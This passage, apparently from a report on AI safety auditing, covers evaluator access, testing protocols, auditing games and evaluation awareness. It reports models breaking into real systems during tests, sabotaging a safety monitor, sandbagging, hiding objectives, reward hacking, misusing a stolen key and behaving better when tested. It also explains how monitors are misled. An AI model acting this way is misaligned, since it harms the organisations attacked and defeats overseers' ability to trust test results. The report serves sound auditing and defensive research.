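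There is some reason to trust METR's honesty here. It reported that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold, and an evaluator trying to please the company would be unlikely to invent that. METR's interpretation is harder to accept on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and its own team was not unanimous. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

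Some of METR's conclusions are easier to check than others. Readers can see the benchmark estimates, which support the claim that progress has accelerated but leave the size of the acceleration uncertain. They can see much less evidence for the claim that AI caused most of it. The conclusion about risk matters most to the public, but the best evidence for it is mostly missing. Readers should treat that conclusion as the opinion of a well-informed expert, which is more useful than Anthropic's word alone but weaker than a result they could check. An auditor could make this difference clear by stating an assurance level.

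In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR said it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Someone who reads a heavily redacted report can't tell whether the hidden material would lead them to accept a conclusion they would otherwise reject, or to reject one they would otherwise accept.

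Cotra gives two further reasons to publish evidence. Companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly through public documents, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share them privately. Publishing also lets outsiders judge the evaluators and spot those who are too friendly to a company. But Cotra accepts that perfect openness is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the prompts it used.

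Anthropic's reason for secrecy is stronger here than for most safety work. Evidence about how AI speeds up research may well show competitors how to speed up theirs, and a faster race could increase the risk. The same reasoning would rarely justify hiding how often a monitor misses dangerous behaviour. A contract could therefore allow redactions of training methods but not of safety failures, except for details that would help an attacker.

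It would also help if a regulator or a second independent evaluator read the unredacted report and stated publicly whether the evidence supports its conclusions. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce sends the full report to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, but a committee within OpenAI's own structure can't give the public the same confidence. Redactions could also expire after a year or two, since many technical secrets in AI lose their value quickly. Readers could then at least check whether the evaluator's judgement had been sound.

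### Whether employees can speak freely

Employees can tell auditors which documents to ask for, but only if they feel safe doing so. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said that an investigation had found a "breach of trust" because the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

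The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public doesn't know what the researchers shared or which rules applied, so it can't tell whose account is right. A company can legitimately fire someone for leaking secrets, even to an evaluator. But if employees don't know which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired, the cautious ones will say very little. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

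The agreements that OpenAI announced five weeks later do contain rules for such conversations. Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

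The rule on confirmation is sensible, because an employee may be mistaken or may have heard only part of a story. The rule on approaches is a more serious obstacle, because an employee who thinks a manager is hiding a safety problem is unlikely to raise it if the company will hear about the conversation first. A better agreement would let any employee speak to the auditor in confidence about safety, protect that employee from dismissal for doing so, and specify which technical secrets remain off limits. The auditor could then look for documents or logs that confirm the account, without telling the company who prompted the search.

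## Running the tests before release

Once an auditor has access, testing takes seven steps, from recording which model the developer handed over to checking that the developer releases the same model to the public. An auditor can take shortcuts at every step, but these shortcuts usually leave traces in the records.

### The seven steps

The auditor first records exactly which versions to test. The record includes a hash of the weights, which is a short string computed from the file that changes if even one weight changes. It also covers the system prompt, tools, filters and any variants, such as a helpful-only model. A product name isn't enough. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, and only the first practised on exercises meant to teach respect for boundaries. The second scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it.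 In its September 2026 assessment of several security incidents, Anthropic concluded that leaving out the exercises had been a mistake. An audit of the first version would have described a model the public never received. If a report gives only a product name, or if scores jump overnight without explanation, the auditor may have lost track of the version.

Next, the auditor writes a threat model, which sets out who or what could cause which harm, and how. Each threat should be specific enough to suggest a test. "Someone could misuse the model" is too vague, but if the threat is that a coding agent could quietly weaken the software that monitors it, the auditor can give the agent some monitoring software to repair. A careless auditor starts with the tests already available and writes the threat model to fit them. A reviewer can spot this by looking for harms that no test covers, or for tests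 that could not have changed the conclusion. The threat model should also allow for faulty conditions. Before the incidents of 2026, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

The third step is elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best possible performance. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained models to underperform unless a password appeared in the prompt. Clever prompting did not reliably restore their full performance, but training them on a single correct answer to the test task always did. This method might not work as well, or at all, on a model that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to. Poor elicitation is easy to see in the logs. For example, the auditor may have counted refusals, broken tools and expired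 time limits as inability, or stopped while the model's score was still rising with each extra attempt.

Tests of tendencies need tasks that resemble real work, partly because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) let an automated auditor build scenarios from real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how well the test transcripts passed for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. But realism can also make the behaviour being tested for harder to detect. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to an automated auditing tool, more natural scenarios led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because some had overlooked the chance to do so. A reviewer should therefore read some of the transcripts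 to check whether the model noticed the opportunity to misbehave. Its good behaviour is weak evidence if, for example, it never opened the file that contained the temptation.

The auditor then attacks the complete system's safeguards as a fraudster or hacker would. Automated attackers need supervision because a language model may refuse the role. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing agents that work through a computer's command line, argues that existing automated auditors either refuse to act as malicious users or fail to draw out harmful results, which makes the tested model look safer than it is. A reviewer can check how many of the planned attacks reached the safeguards. If the attacking model declined to write half of them, the audit has partly measured that model's caution instead of the tested system's safeguards.

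Sixth, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. The auditor has to choose the sample at random after the developer has submitted its results. If the developer has misreported one test in ten, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one misreported test. A sample of the developer's best results suggests that the developer chose it. Scores that exactly match the developer's are also suspicious, because most models give slightly different answers each time.

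Finally, the auditor confirms that the tested version is the one released. If the hash of the weights on the public servers matches the recorded one, the weights are the same. The auditor also has to compare the filters and system prompt, and run a short set of fixed questions through the public service, because the software that serves a model can change its behaviour too. Developers sometimes compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which alters the weights and should prompt new tests. A careless auditor accepts the developer's assurance that nothing important has changed. The reviewer can check for this by comparing the date of the last test with the developer's log of changes.

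### When to test

An auditor has to test the final checkpoint because it is the only version whose results apply directly to the product. But by the time it exists, the developer has spent its training budget and probably announced a launch date.

Tests during training can catch a problem while it is still easy to fix. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed in February that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the exercises and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. It had not detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack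 until late in training.

Test results from early in training can be a poor guide to the finished model. Anthropic measured how readily its models twisted evidence to justify what they were doing, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning and 1.7 near the end. An auditor who reported only the first figure would have faulted the model for a tendency that later training largely removed. Later training could also strengthen other tendencies, so tests during training are better for finding problems than for certifying a model.

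Testing before internal deployment matters because staff may give a new model access to company code or use it to build its successor. The tests have to include tasks from the company's own work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The models mostly behaved normally on work unrelated to the company, so an auditor who tested them only as public chatbots could easily have missed the sabotage.

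The UK AI Security Institute suggests running tests when something happens that raises the risk, such as a model in training overtaking the previous best on general benchmarks, or a developer adding new tools. Outsiders can't easily tell when a model in training has done this unless they work inside the company. Apollo Research argues that independent specialists could review a developer's sensitive training records and publish only their conclusion. They could also apply what they learned at one developer to the next.

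A sensible schedule would include quick automated tests throughout training, a fuller test of tendencies before staff get access, and all seven steps on the version the developer intends to release. A developer in a hurry is most likely to skip the test before staff access, because no customer is waiting for the result.

### The hidden-objective experiment

Auditors usually can't tell how much they have missed. Marks and colleagues avoided this difficulty in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by planting a problem in a model and asking teams to investigate the model without telling them what the problem was.

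The hidden objective involved a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. The researchers invented a list of flaws in such programs, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes or for film recommendations at the end of an answer. They wanted a model that would exploit these flaws and keep quiet about it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt the model and describe three stages of training:

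1. The model read synthetic documents describing 52 flaws.
2. It learned to exploit most of them. The researchers left a few out of this stage, to test whether the model had learned the general aim of pleasing the reward model or only a set of habits.
3. It learned to conceal the objective from people who tried to make it confess.

The rebuilt model exploited the flaws left out of the second stage too. It also told a user that July has 31.0 days, because one of the invented flaws was a preference for unnecessary decimal places.

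Four teams investigated the original model. Three could examine its weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams used three main methods. They searched the training data for documents that might explain the model's odd habits. They also tried unusual prompts, such as asking the model to write the user's side of a conversation, where its training to hide the objective was weaker. And they used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal signals into features that people can try to interpret. In the rebuilt model, one feature was active both when the model exploited a flaw and when it read the documents describing the flaws. An auditor who noticed this could trace a strange remark about July to its cause.

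The experiment supports giving auditors more than chat access, but four teams are too few to show whether the weights or the training data helped more. Two methods of unusual prompting revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of the original model's responses, but in almost none of the rebuilt copy's.

Marks and colleagues also gave the teams no harmless models to investigate, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran an experiment that could. One group prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on purpose. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. A second group spent 160 working hours trying to tell them apart. It caught one sandbagger but wrongly accused all three harmless models. After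 another 80 hours, in which the auditors could also train the models, they caught the second sandbagger but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

The training method works very well for elicitation but is therefore much less useful as proof of sandbagging, because it sometimes improves honest models too. An auditor can use the higher score after training to judge how dangerous a model is without deciding whether the lower one was deliberate. The game was also unusually hard because the first group set out to deceive the second, which makes it more like an audit of a dishonest developer than an ordinary audit.

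### Automated auditing

People can't read enough conversations to cover everything a model might do, so developers increasingly use other models as auditors. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. A Petri test starts with a short instruction, such as to check whether a model will lie to protect its employer. An auditor model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the model tries to use. A judge model then scores the conversation, and people read the most worrying ones. Bloom, a companion tool, examines one behaviour in more depth. Anthropic has since connected the two tools and handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders have more reason to trust its results.

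Researchers measure how well such tools work by planting problems for them to find. In July 2025, Anthropic tested one agent on the hidden-objective model and another on a set of implanted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia or a habit of inventing citations. Treutlein and colleagues tested Anthropic's in-house version of Petri on their three saboteurs and two harmless models, first on its own and then with a person reading its results.

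| Auditor | Task | Success | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's investigator, one run | Find the hidden objective | 13% of runs | No harmless model in the test |
| The same investigator, many runs pooled | Find the hidden objective | 42% | No harmless model in the test |
| Anthropic's red-teaming agent | Find ten implanted behaviours | 7 of 10 | A person had to sort through many suspicious transcripts |
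| AuditBench agent, chat only | Name each model's behaviour | 35.5% of runs | Ten guesses per run, with no penalty for wrong ones |
| AuditBench agent, best extra tool | Name each model's behaviour | 58.0% of runs | Ten guesses per run, with no penalty for wrong ones |
| In-house Petri alone | Find three saboteurs among five models | 1 of 3 | Its average scores did not separate the other two from the harmless models |
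| In-house Petri with a person | Find three saboteurs among five models | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The last two rows show how much a person can add. The automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, some with blatant sabotage. In one, the agent asked a saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, and the saboteur "fixed" it by making it detect nothing. That saboteur had learned to do as much damage as possible, and the agent identified it in its overall report. The other two saboteurs had learned subtler sabotage. Summaries of their individual transcripts usually mentioned it, but it was not evident in the overall report or the average scores, which also reflected many milder faults. The human auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, and sorted all five models correctly within two hours. However, that auditor normally does this job at Anthropic. The saboteurs also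 had no training in hiding what they did, so the result is weak evidence of how well an auditor would detect a careful saboteur.

In AuditBench, the agents often failed to use good evidence. Text completion, which asks a model to continue a piece of raw text instead of answering a question, can reveal things that the model has learned to hide in conversation. But agents given this tool didn't use it at all in two-thirds of runs. It became the best tool once a second model wrote the opening texts for the agents. Giving the agents summaries from Petri lowered their success rate to 30.9%, because they followed Petri's leads and asked fewer questions of their own. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, led the models to confess to faults they didn't have.

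The success rates also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, agents identified more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents. When models had learned from sample conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing, agents averaged only 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble. Today's best models would probably do better than the investigator used here, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

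AuditBench weakens the case for giving auditors the model's weights, since the tools that used the weights did worse overall than the best tools that didn't. But its agents could not search the training data, and searching that kind of data had earlier helped both people and agents find the hidden objective.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, offer a newer method for auditors who can train a model. The auditor trains it on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but adjusts only a small random share of the weights available for training. If the model already has the behaviour, this is often enough to bring it out. If not, the model needs to change more. The researchers compare two scores:

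R = score after training a share p of the weights / score after training all of them

Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. The model showed no sign of this behaviour on their ordinary test prompts. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search had found neither of those last two behaviours in the model. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on. The auditor has to guess what the behaviour is, though not what triggers it. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit, so its practical value is still uncertain.

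For now, automated auditors are useful for finding problems, since a person can check any worrying transcript they produce. They can't establish that a model is safe, because a report of no problems is weak evidence when the tool misses 40% or more of planted behaviours.

### Keeping the tests contained

Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. A review of 141,006 test runs found these cases but missed a fourth, from January, which came to light in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

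All four incidents occurred in exercises built by an outside testing company, Irregular. Claude's task in each exercise was to break into a fictional system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

The faults in the set-up were ordinary ones, and a protocol can address each of them:

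| What went wrong | What a protocol should require |
| --- | --- |
| A misconfiguration left the internet open | Block outside connections by default, and check the block before every test |
| The prompt said there was no internet access | Give limits as instructions ("do not access the internet"), since a claim about the environment may be false |
| The prompt didn't say which systems were off limits | List the permitted targets and actions |
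| A fictional company had the same name as a real website | Check invented names against real ones |
| Some models couldn't reach the intended target | Confirm that the task is solvable, and let the model end it |
| Nobody monitored the runs live | Use a monitor that knows the limits, stops the run and alerts a person |

Anthropic now asks for most of these measures from every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. The incidents suggest adding the name check and the option to stop. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task when its target became unreachable, and seven more times later in the run, but the exercise didn't allow it to stop. It then broke into other organisations' systems.

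Anthropic also wants testers to first have the model try to escape the test environment, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Checking the settings alone would not have stopped the OpenAI models that escaped through an unknown software flaw and then attacked Hugging Face.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude had repeatedly written that everything it saw was simulated. By September it had changed its mind and said it had relied too heavily on the model's own account. Researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in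 a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly, although it found no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to hide what they did.

Further experiments suggest that written limits are not enough for long tests. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so an instruction at the start might have had little effect by the end. Software that blocks forbidden connections doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

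The live monitor also has to be hard to mislead. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A test protocol should therefore have one monitor that reads the model's reasoning and another that sees only the model's actions and network traffic.

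Anthropic's pre-release audit had not found misbehaviour this serious. The company has since built a simulated version of the exercise that can be solved only by exceeding the permitted limits, and now runs it before each release. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Those rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke the models. The newer models also did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was fake.

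Strict containment can make a test less realistic, and some tests need a live connection. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test where the model took unauthorised actions online. For tests of unreleased models that need the internet, Anthropic now works with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its limits. If they can't, the evaluator should use a simulated internet and report the loss of realism as a limitation of the result.

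## When a model behaves differently under test

A sealed, simulated environment makes a test safer, but it also gives the model more clues that its actions have no real effects. A model that behaves well only when it notices such clues could pass an audit and still do harm once people use it.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It doesn't by itself invalidate a test result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a long simulated conversation with a user who had become heavily dependent on the model. Internal signals in an early version of the model suggested that it viewed the conversation as a graded exercise. The model behaved well, repeatedly pointing the user towards other people and a therapist, but we can't tell from the transcript whether it would have done the same for a real user. In other cases, the model appeared to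 think that someone was testing whether it would refuse a request, but it complied anyway.

A test gives misleading results when the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, mainly affects tests of capability and could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. Other changes in behaviour mainly affect tests of how a model tends to behave, usually by making it look better behaved than it is.

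### How researchers measure recognition

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognize testing is to show it a transcript and ask whether the transcript came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits the first systematic measurement to Needham and colleagues, who in 2025 gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

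Li and colleagues updated the method. They ask the model up to five questions about each transcript and average the answers:

P(eval) = number of answers saying "test" / number of questions

The twelve models tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The choice of real transcripts can change the ranking. Every model used as a judge rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a set of real transcripts that includes many of them makes the task easier.

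It is harder for a model to notice a test unprompted than to recognize one when asked. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound on unprompted recognition. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Evaluators can instead count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but this misses any recognition the model doesn't write down.

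Anthropic also checks whether a model has recognized a test without writing that it has. It uses a natural language autoencoder, which turns the network's internal signals at one point in a text into a short description. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic counts a transcript only if these descriptions connect the model's awareness to a choice it made. The table combines these figures with others from Fortune (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

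| Model | Setting | Evidence | Share showing awareness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's automated tests | What the model wrote | About 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's tests | Written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests | Written reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replays of real coding tasks | Written reasoning | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal signals | 35% |
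| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audit | Internal signals | 43% |

Rates based on different kinds of evidence aren't comparable, but both like-for-like pairs show an increase. The rate also depends heavily on the test. Astra's output mentioned being tested about four times as often in Apollo's invented scenarios as in replays of real work. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

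### How recognition changes behaviour

Models often behave better when they are aware of being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same statement barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on this work, used only one environment, and calls the results very tentative.

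In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI report the opposite pattern. They compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose or a false one moved its results substantially, in opposite directions.

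These findings may not conflict, because peralice's sentence hinted at what the benchmark measured. If a model's guess about a test's purpose matters more than whether it suspects it is being tested, counting the remarks in which it voices suspicion will be a poor way to estimate how far off a result is.

Recognizing a test can also inflate a model's capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

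Bad behaviour in a test can be just as hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges its targets to be fake, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But the Claude models that broke into real systems in 2026 had also written that their surroundings were simulated, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss an attack because the model described it as simulated.

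### Models that adapt to the user

A model may also behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *User awareness in frontier models*, which Transluce published in August 2026. They invented or collected 280 user identities, divided equally between famous people in AI, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. They kept the tasks the same and put each identity's email address, name and job into the information that Claude Code gives the model.

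The tasks were to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer and respond to a borderline request. None of them depended on who the user was. Compared with ordinary users, famous AI people had these average effects:

- Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted fell by 1.4 percentage points.
- Its estimated chance of solving a hard problem fell by 1.5 points.
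- Its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale.
- It reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points on the dilemmas.

These average effects are small, but a few people had much larger ones. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Claude's suspicion rose by 14 points when the user appeared to be Emily Bender, another well-known figure in the study. The researchers found no sign that anyone had sought this treatment.

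Zhong and colleagues then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. But written signs of recognition had become much rarer. The older GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

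The study doesn't establish why the newer traces reveal less, and the decline isn't universal. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. One clue is that Claude's confidence shifted by a similar amount with its reasoning turned off, so the identity can affect an answer without the model writing anything about it. OpenAI reports that Astra writes shorter reasoning than its predecessor, sometimes almost none, and can do much more without writing its reasoning out. For the Claude Sonnet models, outsiders also see only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave things out. If a trace doesn't mention something, an auditor therefore can't assume the model didn't notice it.

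Most of these tasks asked what the model would do or how good an answer was, so they are weak evidence about serious misconduct. They do expose a gap in ordinary tests. These often use invented people and companies, so a model that treated a real minister or chief executive differently could still pass.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

In a sandbagging experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor and colleagues compared several ways of catching a model that hides its ability. Reading transcripts worked fairly well in a practice round but failed against a model that had learned to copy a weaker model's answers. Its mistakes looked natural because a weaker model would make them. The auditors said this model was the only one they would be confident deploying.

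Trying different prompts gave misleading results. The auditors expected the right prompt to raise a sandbagging model's score sharply, but even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised the harmless models' scores by as much or more.

Probes did better. These are simple detectors, trained in this case to tell honest from dishonest statements by the network's internal signals. They pointed to the model that sandbagged on many tasks, but one harmless model's habit of using double negatives also set them off. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

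Training a model on one correct answer was the best way to detect and undo sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. But this training also raised the science test score of one model that wasn't sandbagging by 10 percentage points, so the auditors kept accusing that model of sandbagging.

The experiment included only three harmless models, too few to give a general false-alarm rate, and the auditors still accused two of them at the end. One of the three was a small model padded to look larger. The auditors put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, largely because they had expected a model of its apparent size to do better. Real auditors could easily make the same mistake with a model that is worse than its developer claimed.

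Anthropic checked for sandbagging by reviewing 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1's tests on biology, chemistry and hacking, and found no signs of it that would have affected the results. That is some reassurance about clumsy sandbagging, but the UK experiment showed that a model well trained to sandbag can pass a transcript review. A model that sandbagged without such training might be easier to catch, because it might have to plan the deception in its reasoning.

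### Remedies and their limits

Auditors can make tests more realistic by building them from real code and instructions, as Kissane and colleagues did. There is plenty of room for improvement, since on some of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, three leading models gave an average probability above 0.83 that they were being evaluated. But a test may not stay realistic once it is published, because later models can learn about it from their training data. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers filter such details out of that data, but thinks the idea needs more experiments before anyone formally recommends it.

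Testers can replay real usage instead of inventing a scenario. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra write the next turn, while another model simulated the results of any tools Astra used. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of the tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without permission.

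To measure how realistic the replays were, OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the real record from each pair. It chose the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra still mentioned being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which other models had written. Astra still had an advantage over Sol after tasks where either model mentioned being tested were left out. However, a replay of one turn can't reveal misconduct that develops over several days, and old tasks don't cover new uses. The monitor also read the model's reasoning, which Astra tends to keep short.

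An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for signs that the model recognises a test without writing this down, or suppress the signals associated with that recognition and see what changes. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. The difference gives a rough estimate of how much awareness improves the model's test results, though suppressing one signal may disturb others. Anthropic's tool can also produce false descriptions. According to Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on the insides of neural networks, these may name a king whom the text never mentioned, although the general theme is usually right.

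Further training is the best available remedy for sandbagging, but the auditor needs correct answers for each kind of task, because in the UK experiment training on one task didn't reveal sandbagging confined to another. The method is also little help in measuring a model's tendencies, because training the model to behave a certain way changes them.

The most direct check is to compare test results with behaviour in use, as Hsu and Arnesen did:

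gap = success rate in tests − success rate in comparable real situations

A large gap in either direction means the test is a poor guide to that behaviour. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap, but it can only calculate it after people have started using the model. It could use one model's gap to improve the tests for the next, although the next model may respond differently.

Krywko reports a disagreement about how much audits should rely on real use. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who audits AI companies, says that test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced by human review of random samples, because it doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

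Chiodo is right that tests need checking against ordinary use, since a laboratory scenario alone can't show that it is realistic. But Steinhardt's objection is decisive for rare and catastrophic behaviour. A random sample of a million ordinary conversations may contain no opportunity to sabotage a power grid, and by the time one appears it may be too late. Auditors need staged tests for dangers that haven't occurred yet, and samples of real use to judge how far to trust those tests.

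### What the auditor should write

Apollo Research's statement on GPT-6 Astra is a good example to follow. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Despite this large drop, Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, citing the model's high awareness of being tested and the three-day testing period.

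An auditor should state how often the model showed awareness of being tested, how the auditor looked for it and what the auditor couldn't examine. The auditor should also estimate how this awareness affected the results, or say that the effect is unknown. cheema's main criticism of Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 is that it gives little or no indication of the direction or size of this effect.

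For a test of tendency, the conclusion might read:

> The model falsified data in 2 of 1,000 runs. In 400 of the runs, it wrote that it might be in a test. We had no access to its internals, and we do not know whether it would falsify data more often in real use. This result should not count as evidence that the model is safe to use unsupervised.

In a capability test, the auditor should report the best score from any method as a lower bound on the model's ability. If the auditor couldn't train the model, the report should add that a low score may reflect hidden ability.

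## Judging whether the evidence is enough

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 tests of a coding agent and finds no violations of the authorised-task criterion, which forbids the agent to change anything or read anything sensitive without permission. After release, the agent may carry out a million tasks a day, and a fault too rare to appear in the tests could then occur every few minutes.

### What a clean result rules out

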